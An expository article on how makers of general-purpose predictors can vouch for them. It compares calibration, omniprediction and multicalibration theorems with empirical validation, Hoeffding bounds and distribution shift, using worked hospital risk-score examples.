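# Worst-case guarantees and empirical validation for general-purpose predictions

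## Two ways to vouch for a prediction whose use is unknown

A predictor is a model that maps the features of a case to a forecast of its outcome, usually a probability. Many predictors serve people their developers never meet. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a rain forecast, which one person may use to decide whether to carry an umbrella, another whether to hold a party outdoors, and another whether to turn off the sprinklers. Each is a downstream user, someone who chooses actions based on predictions that someone else produced. Each has their own loss, a number that measures how bad an action turned out to be once the outcome is known. Developers usually train a predictor to minimise one chosen loss, but *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) notes that the losses that matter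 downstream may be unknown at training time.

The maker of a general-purpose prediction can vouch for it in two ways. A worst-case guarantee is a proved bound that holds for every member of a stated class of losses, populations or outcome sequences. Empirical validation measures the model's performance on a sample of data. The two overlap more than their names suggest, and both rest on assumptions that can fail once people use the model.

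### One score, two users

Suppose a hospital buys a score that gives each patient's probability p of becoming seriously ill within a day. Nurses use it to decide whether to make an extra bedside check, and they assign a loss of 4 to a missed case and 1 to a false alarm. Doctors use it to decide whether to start a drug with severe side effects. They assign a loss of 4 to treating a patient who did not need the drug and 1 to not treating a patient who did. Correct decisions have a loss of 0.

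When the true probability is p, the nurses' average loss is 4p if they skip the check and 1 − p if they make it. They should check when 4p is larger than 1 − p, which happens when p is above 0.2. The doctors should give the drug when p is larger than 4(1 − p), which happens when p is above 0.8. A patient with a score of 0.5 gets the check but not the drug.

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, give a general formula that also includes the loss from a correctly treated case. If the loss is F for a false alarm, M for a missed case, T for a correctly treated case and zero for leaving a healthy patient untreated, the threshold is F / (F + M − T). In their example of surgery for suspected ovarian cancer, F is 5, M is 95 and T is 15, so the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. They argue that a model usually has no universally best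 threshold, because the losses depend on the setting. For instance, where waiting lists for specialists are long, a false alarm also delays someone else's treatment, so F should be higher.

The nurses and the doctors both use the plug-in response, which means choosing the action that would be best if the prediction were exactly right. Real scores are not exactly right, and the standard justification for acting on them this way is calibration. A score is calibrated if, among patients given probability v, a fraction v fall ill, for every value v that the score takes. If 30% of the patients scored 0.3 fall ill, checking them costs the nurses 0.7 each on average and skipping them costs 1.2, just as the nurses would have calculated from the score alone. The same holds at every other score and for any other costs. Gopalan and Hu prove that with a perfectly calibrated predictor, the plug-in response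 does at least as well as any other rule that uses only the prediction, for every decision task. Conversely, if the plug-in response is the best such rule for every task, the predictor is calibrated. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) calls the property "no regrets".

Now suppose that only 10% of the patients scored 0.3 fall ill. The nurses check them all, for an average loss of 0.9, when skipping them would have given an average loss of 0.4. The doctors leave these patients untreated whether the true rate is 10% or 30%, so the error doesn't increase their loss. How much miscalibration matters therefore depends on the user, and one way to summarise it is by the loss of the user it harms most. The calibration decision loss, which Gopalan and Hu describe in their survey, is the most that anyone with payoffs between 0 and 1 can lose by acting on the predictions as given instead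 of correcting for their errors. It is at most twice the average gap between a score and the rate of illness among patients with that score. If the average gap is 0.03, no such user loses more than 0.06.

Calibration is also weak in other ways. If one patient in ten falls ill, a score that gives everybody 0.1 is perfectly calibrated, but nurses using it never check anyone and doctors never treat anyone. A score can also be calibrated over all patients but badly wrong for a small group with a particular medical history, because errors in a small group barely affect the overall figures.

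### What "worst case" can mean

A test measures a predictor's performance for one use, while a guarantee covers many. A test might show that the average loss under the nurses' costs is about 0.30 on patients like the ones sampled. Under a typical guarantee, for every loss in a stated class, the plug-in response does at most some small amount worse than the best rule in a comparison class, which is a set of alternative rules fixed beforehand. A predictor with this property is an omnipredictor. The test's figure is absolute, but the guarantee's is relative to the comparison class, so if every rule in that class is poor, the predictor can be poor too without breaking the bound.

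"Every" can range over several different things, and authors do not always say at the outset which one they mean.

A worst-case guarantee may hold for every user's loss function. The calibration result above is an example, since it holds for the nurses, the doctors and anyone else who acts on the score.

A worst-case guarantee can cover a range of populations. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to minimise the loss on the worst population in a set of plausible ones, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss on the data at hand. Someone has to choose the set. If it is too broad, the model becomes too conservative to fit the real data well, and if it is too narrow, it leaves out changes that matter. The loss function stays fixed throughout.

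The worst case may also range over outcome sequences. In the setting that Liu and colleagues study, a forecaster sees one case at a time, issues a probability, and then learns the outcome before the next case arrives. The outcomes may follow any pattern, including one that an opponent designs to make the forecaster do badly. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives spam filtering as a case where this caution makes sense, because nobody can assume that new spam comes from the same distribution as the old. Such theorems bound regret, which is the forecaster's total loss over the sequence minus that of the best single rule in the comparison class, picked with hindsight. The forecaster can therefore still do badly on some days, or even for a month if the sequence is long enough.

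Finally, the worst case may be taken over every possible truth consistent with what a user knows about a forecast. Suppose the hospital has equal numbers of patients scored 0.1 and 0.3, and knows only that 20% of the combined group fall ill. The scores may be exactly right, or they may be reversed, with 30% of the patients scored 0.1 falling ill and 10% of those scored 0.3. A cautious user can choose the minimax rule, which has the smallest worst-case loss across all such possibilities. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) takes this approach.

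These meanings are easy to confuse, and the most harmful confusion is between losses and populations. A promise that a score will serve every user is usually not a promise that it will serve every hospital. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) notes that omniprediction takes the underlying distribution as fixed. Suppose the score is perfectly calibrated in the hospital that developed it, but in a second hospital only 10% of patients scored 0.3 fall ill. The nurses there lose 0.5 on each such patient by trusting the score. The theorem is still true, because it covers every possible loss only in the first hospital.

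Some theorems, such as the bounds of Liu and colleagues, hold for a whole class of losses and for arbitrary outcomes at once. But they require the forecaster to keep learning outcomes and adjusting its predictions, so they don't cover a score that its maker froze before selling it.

### A test is a guarantee for one population

A test also comes with a theorem. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how far the average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. In the form that Seldin gives, if a predictor is fixed before the test, the test has n independent cases and each loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average loss on the test is within

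√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the average loss in the population that the cases came from. With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05 the margin is the square root of 3.69/2,000, or about 0.043.

The nurses' losses run from 0 to 4, so they must divide by 4 before using the formula and multiply by 4 afterwards, which gives a margin of about 0.17 in their own units. Suppose that out of every 100 patients in the test, 5 are missed cases and 10 are false alarms, for an average loss of 0.30. If one patient in ten falls ill, never checking anybody gives an average loss of 0.40, which is less than 0.30 plus 0.17. On this calculation, the nurses cannot be confident that using the score is better than ignoring it. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the losses. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, also gives a Bernstein-type bound, which uses their variance. If the variance in this example is known,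 the margin falls to about 0.08, which is small enough to show that using the score is better. More data also narrows the margin, but halving it takes four times as many cases. Reducing Hoeffding's margin to 0.01, for losses rescaled to run from 0 to 1, would take more than 18,000 cases.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for a population of any shape, whether illness is rare or common and whether the score is good or useless. In that sense an ordinary test already contains a worst-case guarantee over populations, provided the test cases come from the same population as the cases on which people will use the model.

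A test can also serve more than one user. If the tester keeps the 1,000 scores and outcomes, a later user with a different loss function can compute their own test loss from them, and the 95% applies to that user as it did to the nurses. But it applies to each user separately, so among a hundred users, as many as five on average could get a misleading figure. To be 95% sure that none of the hundred is misled, one replaces 2/δ in the formula with 200/δ, which widens the margin only from 0.043 to 0.064. Seldin uses the same correction when a developer tests many models and keeps the one with the best result. That result is partly luck, so the margin has to widen to allow for every model tested. Seldin adds that this accounting tends to break down when many research groups try their methods on one public dataset and publish the best results, and that many popular datasets are heavily overfitted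 for this reason.

### When the model moves

When a hospital adopts a score that another hospital tested, the arithmetic of that test is still correct, but the new cases may not come from the same distribution as the tested ones. The population on which people actually use the score is the deployment distribution. If it differs from the tested population, the test has estimated the wrong quantity, and a larger test of the same kind would only estimate that quantity more precisely.

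Duan and colleagues distinguish two ways in which the populations can differ. In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, but the chance of the outcome given the features does not. For example, a second hospital may have older patients, but a patient of a given age and condition is at the same risk in both hospitals. In concept shift, which often accompanies covariate shift, the chance of the outcome given the features changes. This can happen if the second hospital gives antibiotics earlier, so that patients with the same readings fall ill less often, or if its laboratory uses a different test kit, so that the same reading reflects a different condition.

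Covariate shift can make a calibrated score wrong, though the predictions would stay correct if the predictor gave every patient's true risk. Suppose that half of the patients scored 0.2 have a true risk of 0.1 and the other half have a true risk of 0.3, so the score is right on average. In a hospital where three quarters of the patients with that score belong to the higher-risk group, 25% of them fall ill, and the score is too low even though no individual's risk has changed. Concept shift is worse because it can make even a predictor that was exactly right before wrong.

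*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) defines internal validation as testing a model on the same patient population used to build it, for example by setting some patients aside. This can reveal overfitting, meaning that the model has learned accidents of its training data, but it does not show how the model will perform at other hospitals. Even for the original population, the results need careful interpretation. In cross-validation, a common form of internal validation, developers split the data into parts, or folds, and test a model on each fold after training it on the rest. Gorriz points out that these training sets overlap, so the results from different folds are not independent and the simple Hoeffding margin does not carry over to them. Adding more folds does not necessarily add evidence. The average result also describes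 several models, each trained on part of the data, while the hospital will use a model trained on all of it.

External validation tests a model on a new set of patients, either from the same place at a different time (temporal validation) or from a different place (geographic validation). Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, call it an important but often neglected part of research on prediction models, and describe the steps, from establishing a high-quality dataset to evaluating clinical usefulness. A good result shows that the model predicted well in one new setting. Van Calster and colleagues regard a single external study as only a snapshot of one place and period, and they object to calling a model "validated" on that basis.

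The most relevant check for a hospital deciding whether to switch the score on is local validation, a test on its own patients. This check comes closest to meeting the condition behind Hoeffding's inequality. Van Calster and colleagues recommend it before a model goes into use at any particular site, and they cite a rule of thumb that an external validation should include at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome, which means 1,000 to 2,000 patients if one in ten falls ill. The test uses past patients, so the hospital is still assuming that next year's admissions will resemble last year's. Using the score can itself undermine that assumption. If the nurses' extra checks prevent some of the illness, patients with high scores will fall ill less often than predicted, and a later test may therefore find the score miscalibrated.

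## Theorems that hold for every user's costs

A hospital that tests a score on its own patients learns how well it serves the users whose costs went into the test. Since 2021, computer scientists have proved theorems about users whose costs nobody knew when the developer trained the model. The developer trains one predictor, and each user applies the plug-in response to its predictions without going back to the data. These theorems assume a fixed population. Theorems for new populations, or for outcomes that follow no fixed distribution, need different assumptions.

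### Why a model fitted to one loss can fail another user

*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) considers outcomes between 0 and 1. For one kind of case, the outcome is 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0.8 and 1. A model trained to minimise squared error learns the mean, which is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 (the paper prints 0.45). A model trained to minimise absolute error learns the median, about 0.83. A user who cares about absolute error has an average loss of 0.43 with the mean, compared with 0.38 with the median. The user can't recover the median from the mean, because many distributions with different medians have a mean of 0.54. For example, if the outcome is always 0.54, the median is also 0.54.

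*Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions* (Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2024) gives a commercial version. A retailer sells an item for $1 a unit and must decide how much to stock. The wholesale price c changes daily, so the forecaster doesn't know it when training the model. Stocking t units when demand is y gives a loss of ct − min(t, y), and the best stock is the level that demand exceeds with probability c. If demand follows the distribution above, the retailer should stock about 0.83 when c is $0.50 and nothing when c is above $0.60. The retailer can't work out either amount from a forecast of mean demand alone, which is 0.54.

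A forecaster who wants to serve every price therefore has to predict more than the mean. One option is to split the range of demand into 1/ε narrow intervals and predict the probability of each. About 1/ε^(2/3) numbers are enough if, for each fixed action, the loss has a bounded slope and is a convex function of the outcome, meaning that its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. The retailer's loss meets both conditions. This reduction matters because the learning algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of values it predicts.

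When an outcome is yes or no, a single probability describes its whole distribution, so a developer who knew every case's true probability could serve every user. But developers fit models of some limited form, and the best model of that form can depend on the user. Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with two features, x₁ and x₂, and a true probability of x₁/(x₁ + x₂). The nurses in the earlier example, who act when the probability is above 0.2, should check a patient when x₂ is less than 4x₁. The doctors, who act when it is above 0.8, should give the drug when x₁ is more than 4x₂. Both boundaries are straight lines, but their slopes differ, so a linear score fitted for the nurses puts patients in the wrong order for the doctors. Recalibrating the score doesn't fix this, because it leaves the order unchanged.

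### Being right in many overlapping groups

The tools for building one predictor for everybody came from research on fairness. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender whose algorithm gives everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying. If that probability is the community's true average, the predictions are calibrated within the community, but the lender still turns away members who would repay. The paper proposes fixing a large collection of groups in advance and requiring the predictions to be calibrated within each one. The groups may overlap, and they can include every group that a simple computation can identify, such as those defined by any combination of four attributes.

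Write p(x) for the prediction on a case with features x, and y for its outcome, 1 or 0. A predictor is multiaccurate with error α if, for every group S in the collection,

| average of y − p(x) over the cases in S | ≤ α.

It is multicalibrated if the same holds at each predicted value v within each group:

| average of y − v over the cases in S with p(x) = v | ≤ α,

leaving aside a small fraction of each group, since some values of v may have very few cases. The difference between the two conditions is easy to see in a group where everyone's true probability is 0.5. A predictor that gives 1 to half of the group and 0 to the other half has the right average, so it passes the multiaccuracy condition there, but it fails multicalibration badly.

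The algorithm for multiaccuracy begins by predicting 0.5 for everyone. It then goes through the groups and compares each group's average prediction with its average outcome. Whenever the gap is larger than α, it shifts every prediction in the group by the gap, keeping the results between 0 and 1. It stops when no group is off by more than α.

Fixing one group can worsen the errors in another that overlaps it, but the process still ends because every correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities. Shifting a group's predictions by a gap of δ lowers their mean squared distance from the truth within that group by at least δ². If every group contains at least a fraction γ of the population, each correction lowers the distance over the whole population by at least α²γ. That distance starts at no more than 1/4, so an algorithm that measures the averages exactly makes at most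 1/(4α²γ) corrections. This limit is 1,000 when α is 0.05 and the smallest group is a tenth of the population. For multicalibration, the algorithm applies the same correction to slices of a group, each made up of cases with roughly the same prediction.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also show that multicalibration sacrifices little accuracy. For any set of existing predictors, there is a multicalibrated predictor whose mean squared error is within 6α of that of the best predictor in the set. If the correction changes a predictor's outputs a lot, it makes them more accurate. The computationally demanding step is finding a group that violates the condition. They prove that this is about as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule slightly better than guessing whenever the class contains one that is clearly better. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time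 for some collections of groups must grow as a power of the number of groups.

### The omniprediction inequality

Gopalan and colleagues proved that a multicalibrated predictor leads to good decisions under a very wide range of costs, even though the definition of multicalibration does not involve costs.

Fix a class of losses and a comparison class C of rules, each of which assigns an action c(x) to every case. For a loss ℓ(a, y), the plug-in response to a prediction p is the action a that minimises p·ℓ(a, 1) + (1 − p)·ℓ(a, 0). Call it k(p). The predictor is an omnipredictor with error ε if, for every loss ℓ in the class,

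E[ ℓ(k(p(x)), y) ] ≤ min over c in C of E[ ℓ(c(x), y) ] + ε.

The predictor on the left of the inequality must be the same for every loss, while the best rule on the right can differ for each loss and be chosen with full knowledge of the costs. The true probabilities satisfy the inequality with ε = 0 for any losses and any comparison class, so an omnipredictor is a good enough substitute for them on these particular losses and rules.

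A numerical example contains most of the proof. Suppose 100 patients have a score of 0.3, 30 of them fall ill, and a rival rule picks 60 of the 100 for a bedside check. If the rule's choices are uncorrelated with illness among these patients, it checks 60% of those who fall ill and 60% of those who don't, which is 18 and 42 patients. For the nurses, each of the 12 missed cases costs 4 and each of the 42 false alarms costs 1, a total of 90. The plug-in response to a score of 0.3 is to check all 100 patients, which costs 70. Among patients with the same score, the rule amounts to checking people at random, which can't cost less than the best single action.

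The general argument uses a version of multicalibration based on covariance. The predictor sorts cases into bins and predicts, for each bin, the fraction q of its cases that have the outcome. Within each bin, the covariance between the rule's action c(x) and the outcome y is at most α in absolute value, though the theorem needs this only on average over the bins. Let c₁ be the rule's average action over the cases in the bin with outcome 1, c₀ its average over those with outcome 0, and m its average over the whole bin.

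If the loss is convex in the action, the average loss cannot rise when the rule's action is replaced by its average c₁ on every case with outcome 1 and by its average c₀ on every case with outcome 0. This is because, by Jensen's inequality, a convex function of an average is no larger than the average of the function. Nobody could use the replacement as a rule, since it depends on the outcome, but its average loss is a lower bound on the average loss of the rule c.

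The covariance is equal to both q(c₁ − m) and (1 − q)(m − c₀). Since its absolute value is at most α, c₁ and c₀ are each close to m unless few cases have the corresponding outcome. If the loss changes by at most B for each unit of action, replacing both c₁ and c₀ with m adds at most αB for each outcome, or 2αB in total.

The rule is now a constant action m for the whole bin. The plug-in response is also constant in the bin, and it is the best constant action because the prediction q is exactly the bin's outcome rate. The plug-in response's loss is therefore at most the loss of c plus 2αB. This holds in each bin, for every rule in C and every convex loss with slope at most B. If the nurses' action is the probability of making a check, their loss has a slope of at most 4, so α = 0.005 gives an omnipredictor with an error of 0.04 for the nurses.

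Now suppose that the 60 patients the rule picks include 27 of the 30 who fall ill. The covariance is 0.27 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the rule costs 12 + 33 = 45, well below 70. The training algorithm looks for such rules by running a weak learner on each bin that is not too small. When the learner returns a rule correlated with the outcome, the algorithm splits the bin in two. Here the 60 patients would get a new score of 27/60 = 0.45 and the other 40 a score of 3/40 = 0.075. The nurses would then check only the 60, at a cost of 45, the same as the rival rule. When there are too many bins, the algorithm merges those with nearly equal outcome rates, and it stops when the learner finds nothing more to split.

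The guarantee can fail when losses are not convex. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three yes-or-no features, in which all eight combinations are equally likely and the outcome is 1 when an even number of features are present. No weighted sum of the features is correlated with the outcome, so predicting 0.5 for everyone is perfectly multicalibrated for these sums. A user who acts on that prediction is wrong half the time, but a simple rule that predicts 1 when at least two features are present is right three times out of four. This rule applies a cut-off to a weighted sum, and the proof fails at that step. If a developer wants users to do as well as any yes-or-no rule of this kind, the training algorithm has to include the rules themselves, not only the weighted sums they use.

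### Replacing real outcomes with simulated ones

Later work derives the same inequality without needing convexity. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) traces this approach to a 2021 paper by Dwork and colleagues on outcome indistinguishability. This condition compares each case's real outcome with a simulated one that equals 1 with probability p(x), where x is the case's features. The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability for a set of tests if no test gives noticeably different results on the real and simulated outcomes.

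In loss outcome indistinguishability, the tests compare losses on real and simulated outcomes. A predictor usually achieves it by meeting two conditions. For every loss, the average loss of each rule in the comparison class must be within ε of its average loss on simulated outcomes, and the same must hold for the plug-in response. These conditions imply the omniprediction inequality. In the simulation, p(x) is the true probability, so no rule beats the plug-in response. Moving from real to simulated outcomes changes the plug-in response's average loss by at most ε, and moving back changes the rule's by at most ε. On real outcomes, the plug-in response's average loss is therefore at most 2ε above that of any rule in the class.

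Because y is 0 or 1, one can write ℓ(a, y) = ℓ(a, 0) + y·Δ(a), where Δ(a) = ℓ(a, 1) − ℓ(a, 0) is how much more action a costs if the event happens. When the action for a case is a(x), the gap between the real and simulated losses is the size of

E[ Δ(a(x)) · (y − p(x)) ].

For the nurses, Δ is −1 for a check and 4 for a skipped check. The condition on a rival rule therefore holds if the predictions are right on average among the patients the rule checks and among those it skips, which is multiaccuracy for those two groups. The condition on the plug-in response involves only groups defined by the prediction, so overall calibration is enough. For one known user, decision calibration is enough. Calibrated multiaccuracy combines overall calibration with multiaccuracy. It is weaker than multicalibration because the calibration doesn't have to hold inside each group.

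### How much data the guarantees need

Training a model for one known loss, to within ε of the best rule in a class, takes a number of cases that grows as 1/ε². According to Okoroafor and colleagues, an earlier omniprediction procedure based on loss outcome indistinguishability needed a number that grows as 1/ε¹⁰. For ε = 0.05, ignoring constants, that is about 10 trillion cases instead of 400. Okoroafor and colleagues reduced the number needed for omniprediction to nearly 1/ε², so serving every user takes hardly more data than serving one. Their result covers all bounded convex losses and many non-convex ones, including any loss that a user with fixed costs incurs by following the plug-in response.

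The saving comes from a weaker form of calibration called proper calibration. Ordinary calibration is checked on patients with the same score, such as 0.3, while proper calibration is checked on all patients scored at or below a cut-off, for every cut-off. Such a group contains many more patients, so its average outcome is easier to estimate. Proper calibration is still enough for decisions, because any user's plug-in response can be built from choices that switch at a cut-off.

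This method produces a randomised predictor, so the same patient may get different scores on two occasions. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, remove the randomness for proper losses, which are losses for which reporting the true probability is best. They start from the fact that essentially every proper loss is a mixture of simple ones, in which the user acts when the prediction is above a threshold θ and incurs a loss of θ for a false alarm and 1 − θ for a missed case. Up to scale, the nurses' loss has θ = 0.2 and the doctors' has θ = 0.8.

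The algorithm fits the best rule for each threshold on a grid and then merges the rules into one score. If the nurses and doctors are the only users, a patient's score is above 0.8 when both rules recommend acting, 0.2 or less when neither does, and in between when only the nurses' rule does. Sometimes the doctors' rule recommends the drug for a patient whom the nurses' rule would leave unchecked. The algorithm resolves this contradiction by setting the score according to how often such patients fell ill in the data.

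Gibbs and Tibshirani also prove that achieving omniprediction through calibrated multiaccuracy or multicalibration takes more data than necessary. With n cases, no method can guarantee a calibrated multiaccuracy error below the order of n^(−2/5), whereas omniprediction error can be reduced to about n^(−1/2). The gap appears even when the predictor must be multiaccurate for only one function of one feature. Calibration error is easier to keep low when the predictor uses few distinct values, because each value then has many cases behind it, but multiaccuracy requires enough values to follow how the risk changes with the feature.

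However, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that this result depends on how one measures calibration error. Gibbs and Tibshirani use the expected calibration error, the average gap between each separate score and the outcome rate at that score. The penalty disappears if one requires only proper calibration, which Okoroafor and colleagues achieve together with multiaccuracy at close to the best possible rate. Okoroafor (2026) reports in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* that multicalibration, as usually defined, does need more data, about 1/ε³ cases for a finite collection of groups.

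A panpredictor serves any loss and any group at once. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single medical risk score for intensive-care doctors, discharge planners and actuaries, who have different losses and care about different patients. For every loss and every group in a collection fixed beforehand, the plug-in response must do nearly as well within the group as the best comparison rule for that group. The permitted error is ε/√P, where P is the group's share of the population, so a group that makes up 1% of patients is allowed ten times the error of the whole population. The number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups and comparison rules.

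| Guarantee with error ε | Cases needed grow as | At ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule for one known loss | 1/ε² | 400 |
| Omniprediction | 1/ε² | 400 |
| Panprediction, randomised scores | 1/ε² | 400 |
| Panprediction, fixed scores | 1/ε³ | 8,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy | at least 1/ε^2.5 | 1,800 |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 8,000 |

These figures leave out constants, logarithms and the complexity of the comparison class, so they are useful for comparing the rows but not for planning a study.

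### What an omnipredictor can get wrong

Most known methods for building omnipredictors also make them calibrated or multiaccurate in some form. In October 2026, Casacuberta and colleagues proved that this isn't necessary, since an omnipredictor can be wrong by 1/4 on average over the whole population.

The three-feature example shows why. The outcome is 1 for half of the cases, and predicting 0.5 for everyone is an omnipredictor for convex losses when the comparison class consists of weighted sums. Suppose we raise the prediction to 1 for every case where the outcome is 1 and leave the rest at 0.5. Moving a prediction towards the truth never makes the plug-in response worse, so the new predictor is also an omnipredictor. But its average prediction is 0.75, while the outcome occurs in only half of the cases. If each case were a patient and the outcome were admission to hospital, doctors and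 nurses deciding about one patient at a time would do no worse than before. But a manager who planned beds by adding up the predictions would expect 75 admissions for every 50 that occurred. The omniprediction inequality doesn't rule out this error because it covers only losses calculated separately for each case.

Loss outcome indistinguishability is a stronger guarantee. Suppose the comparison class contains a neutral action, one with the same loss whatever happens. For the nurses, checking a patient with probability 0.8 is neutral, since the average loss is 0.8 whether or not the patient falls ill. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that loss outcome indistinguishability with error α then implies a form of calibration with error α and a form of multiaccuracy with error 2α. A buyer who needs the scores to be right on average, as well as useful for decisions, therefore has reason to ask for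 the stronger property.

Even then, the guarantee about decisions is only relative to the comparison class. In the three-feature example, a predictor that is useless in practice meets the bound because the weighted sums are useless too. Comparing the predictor with the truth would be better, but Gibbs and Tibshirani show that this is about as hard as learning every case's true probability. If we assume only that the probability changes gradually with k features, the error in estimating it from n cases shrinks no faster than n^(−1/(k+2)). With ten features, an error of 0.1 would take on the order of a trillion cases.

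The inequality also holds only on average over the population. All of an omnipredictor's error of 0.02 could fall on 2% of the patients, who would each be worse off by a full unit of loss. Gopalan and colleagues extend their theorem to subgroups, with an error that grows in proportion to 1/P, and panprediction improves this to 1/√P. But both extensions cover only groups that the developer included before training.

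The basic theorem also doesn't cover losses that vary from patient to patient. A hospital might consider a missed case worse when the patient lives alone, but a loss that depends only on the action and the outcome can't account for that. A panpredictor can if patients who live alone are one of its groups, because the hospital can then apply a different loss to them.

Both sides of the inequality are averages over the population the training data came from, so the inequality is not guaranteed to hold at another hospital with different patients.

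### Why a buyer may be unable to check the promise

A developer who runs one of these algorithms knows from how it works that the guarantee holds with high probability, but a buyer or regulator usually sees only the finished model. Okoroafor studied how hard it is to estimate the multicalibration error of a model that someone else trained, given fresh cases with known outcomes.

The difficulty is mostly computational. Within a single group, a model's scores may be too high at some values and too low at others, and the multicalibration error adds up the sizes of these gaps. To find the group with the largest total, the obvious method tries every combination of "too high" and "too low" across the model's distinct scores and searches over the groups for each one. A model with 20 distinct scores needs about a million searches, and one with 100 needs about 10³⁰. Okoroafor proved that no efficient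 method exists in general, even for a good approximation, unless some problems that computer scientists consider intractable turn out to be easy. This is true even for some collections of groups where a single search is fast. For those collections, training a new multicalibrated predictor is easier than measuring how multicalibrated an existing one is.

With fewer than 400 searches, an auditor can still estimate the error of a model with 100 distinct scores to within about a factor of ten. They can also measure the swap multicalibration error, which allows a different group at each score and takes only two searches per score. It is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a low value means the ordinary error is low too, but a high value does not prove that the model is bad. The best known method for estimating the swap error also takes more data.

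Some buyers see only the scores and outcomes, not the features, so they can't test calibration within groups. Even for overall calibration, *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* reports that neither the expected calibration error nor the calibration decision loss, which measures how much a user can lose by trusting the scores, can be estimated efficiently from such data. Estimation is difficult because a model may give every patient a slightly different score, leaving only one outcome per score.

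The smooth calibration error is easy to estimate. It is the largest average of w(p)·(y − p) over weight functions w that change gradually with the score, so it pools neighbouring scores and can hide errors that matter. Suppose half the patients score 0.49 and all of them fall ill, while the other half score 0.51 and all stay well. The smooth calibration error is about 0.005, but a user who acts above 0.5 gets every patient wrong and could get every patient right by doing the opposite.

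The known remedy is to add random noise to each score before acting on it. If the noise has a range of about the square root of the smooth calibration error, the user does nearly as well as with the closest calibrated predictor, and the extra loss is of the same order as the noise. For a smooth calibration error of 0.01, the noise would be up to 0.1 in either direction, which could easily change the decision for a patient whose score is near the threshold.

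A buyer who has the features and knows their own costs can check the part of the guarantee that applies to them by listing the rules they might use instead of the model and comparing their average losses with the model's on the buyer's own cases. With 50 rules and 1,000 cases, the Hoeffding margin, corrected for testing the model and all 50 rules, is about 0.062 for losses between 0 and 1. The buyer has to rely on the developer's account of the training for other users' costs and for rules that nobody listed.

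## Theorems that hold when the population or the outcomes change

A hospital that buys a score trained elsewhere needs a guarantee that covers its own patients. Some theorems extend a guarantee from the source population, which supplied the training data, to a target population, where people use the score. Others bound a forecaster's regret on any sequence of outcomes, without assuming a stable population.

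### Carrying an average to a new population

Suppose a score's errors depend on age. The illness rate is 0.01 higher than the average score among young patients and 0.04 lower among old patients. In a source population that is 80% young, the errors cancel, because 0.8 × 0.01 − 0.2 × 0.04 = 0, and the average score equals the illness rate. In a target population that is 30% young, the average error is 0.3 × 0.01 − 0.7 × 0.04 = −0.025. A manager there who plans beds by adding up the scores would expect 25 more ill patients per thousand than there are.

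The source data are enough to work this out for any mix of ages. Let w(x) be the density ratio, meaning how many times as common cases with features x are in the target as in the source. Here it is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for the young and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for the old. Under covariate shift, a patient with given features has the same risk in both populations, so

E_target[ y − p(x) ] = E_source[ w(x)·(y − p(x)) ].

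In other words, the average error in the target is the source error reweighted by the density ratio. The developer may not know w, but can make the right-hand side small for many possible weights at once. This is multiaccuracy with weight functions c(x) in place of groups: the size of E_source[ c(x)·(y − p(x)) ] must be at most α for every c in a class. Writing w as c + (w − c), and using the fact that no single error is larger than 1, gives

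| E_target[ y − p(x) ] | ≤ α + E_source| w(x) − c(x) |.

The error in the target is therefore small if the density ratio lies near some function in the class.

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, compare this approach with propensity scoring, the usual way to correct for a change of population. For each new target, an analyst who uses propensity scoring has to collect features from the target, estimate the probability that a case with those features came from the source rather than the target, and reweight the source outcomes accordingly. Kim and colleagues call a predictor universally adaptable if, in any target, its average error is at most slightly larger than that of propensity scoring. They prove that multiaccurate predictors are universally adaptable, with an extra error of at most α plus the average gap between the estimated weights and the true ones.

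The bound can be loose. If the developer had checked the score only for a population that is 40% young, the weights would be 0.5 and 3, which differ from the true weights by 0.2 on average. The theorem's bound on the error would then be above 0.2, although the actual error is 0.025. Checking the young and the old separately works much better, because if the error is at most α in each group, it is at most α in every mix of the two.

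Kim and colleagues tested the idea on two US health surveys linked to death records. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 20,050 adults from the first survey, and used ridge regression, a form of linear regression, to find and correct its errors. They then used the forest to estimate the 15-year death rate in the second survey from its participants' features. The true rates were 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second, so reusing the first survey's rate gives an error of 10.1 percentage points. Propensity scoring reduced the error to 2.4 points, the uncorrected forest to 1.1 and the corrected forest to 0.5. Among people aged 18 to 24, of whom 2.2% died, the correction reduced the forest's error from 6.0 points to 1.8, but among those aged 75 and over, it increased the error from 0.5 points to 2.2.

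### From averages to individual decisions

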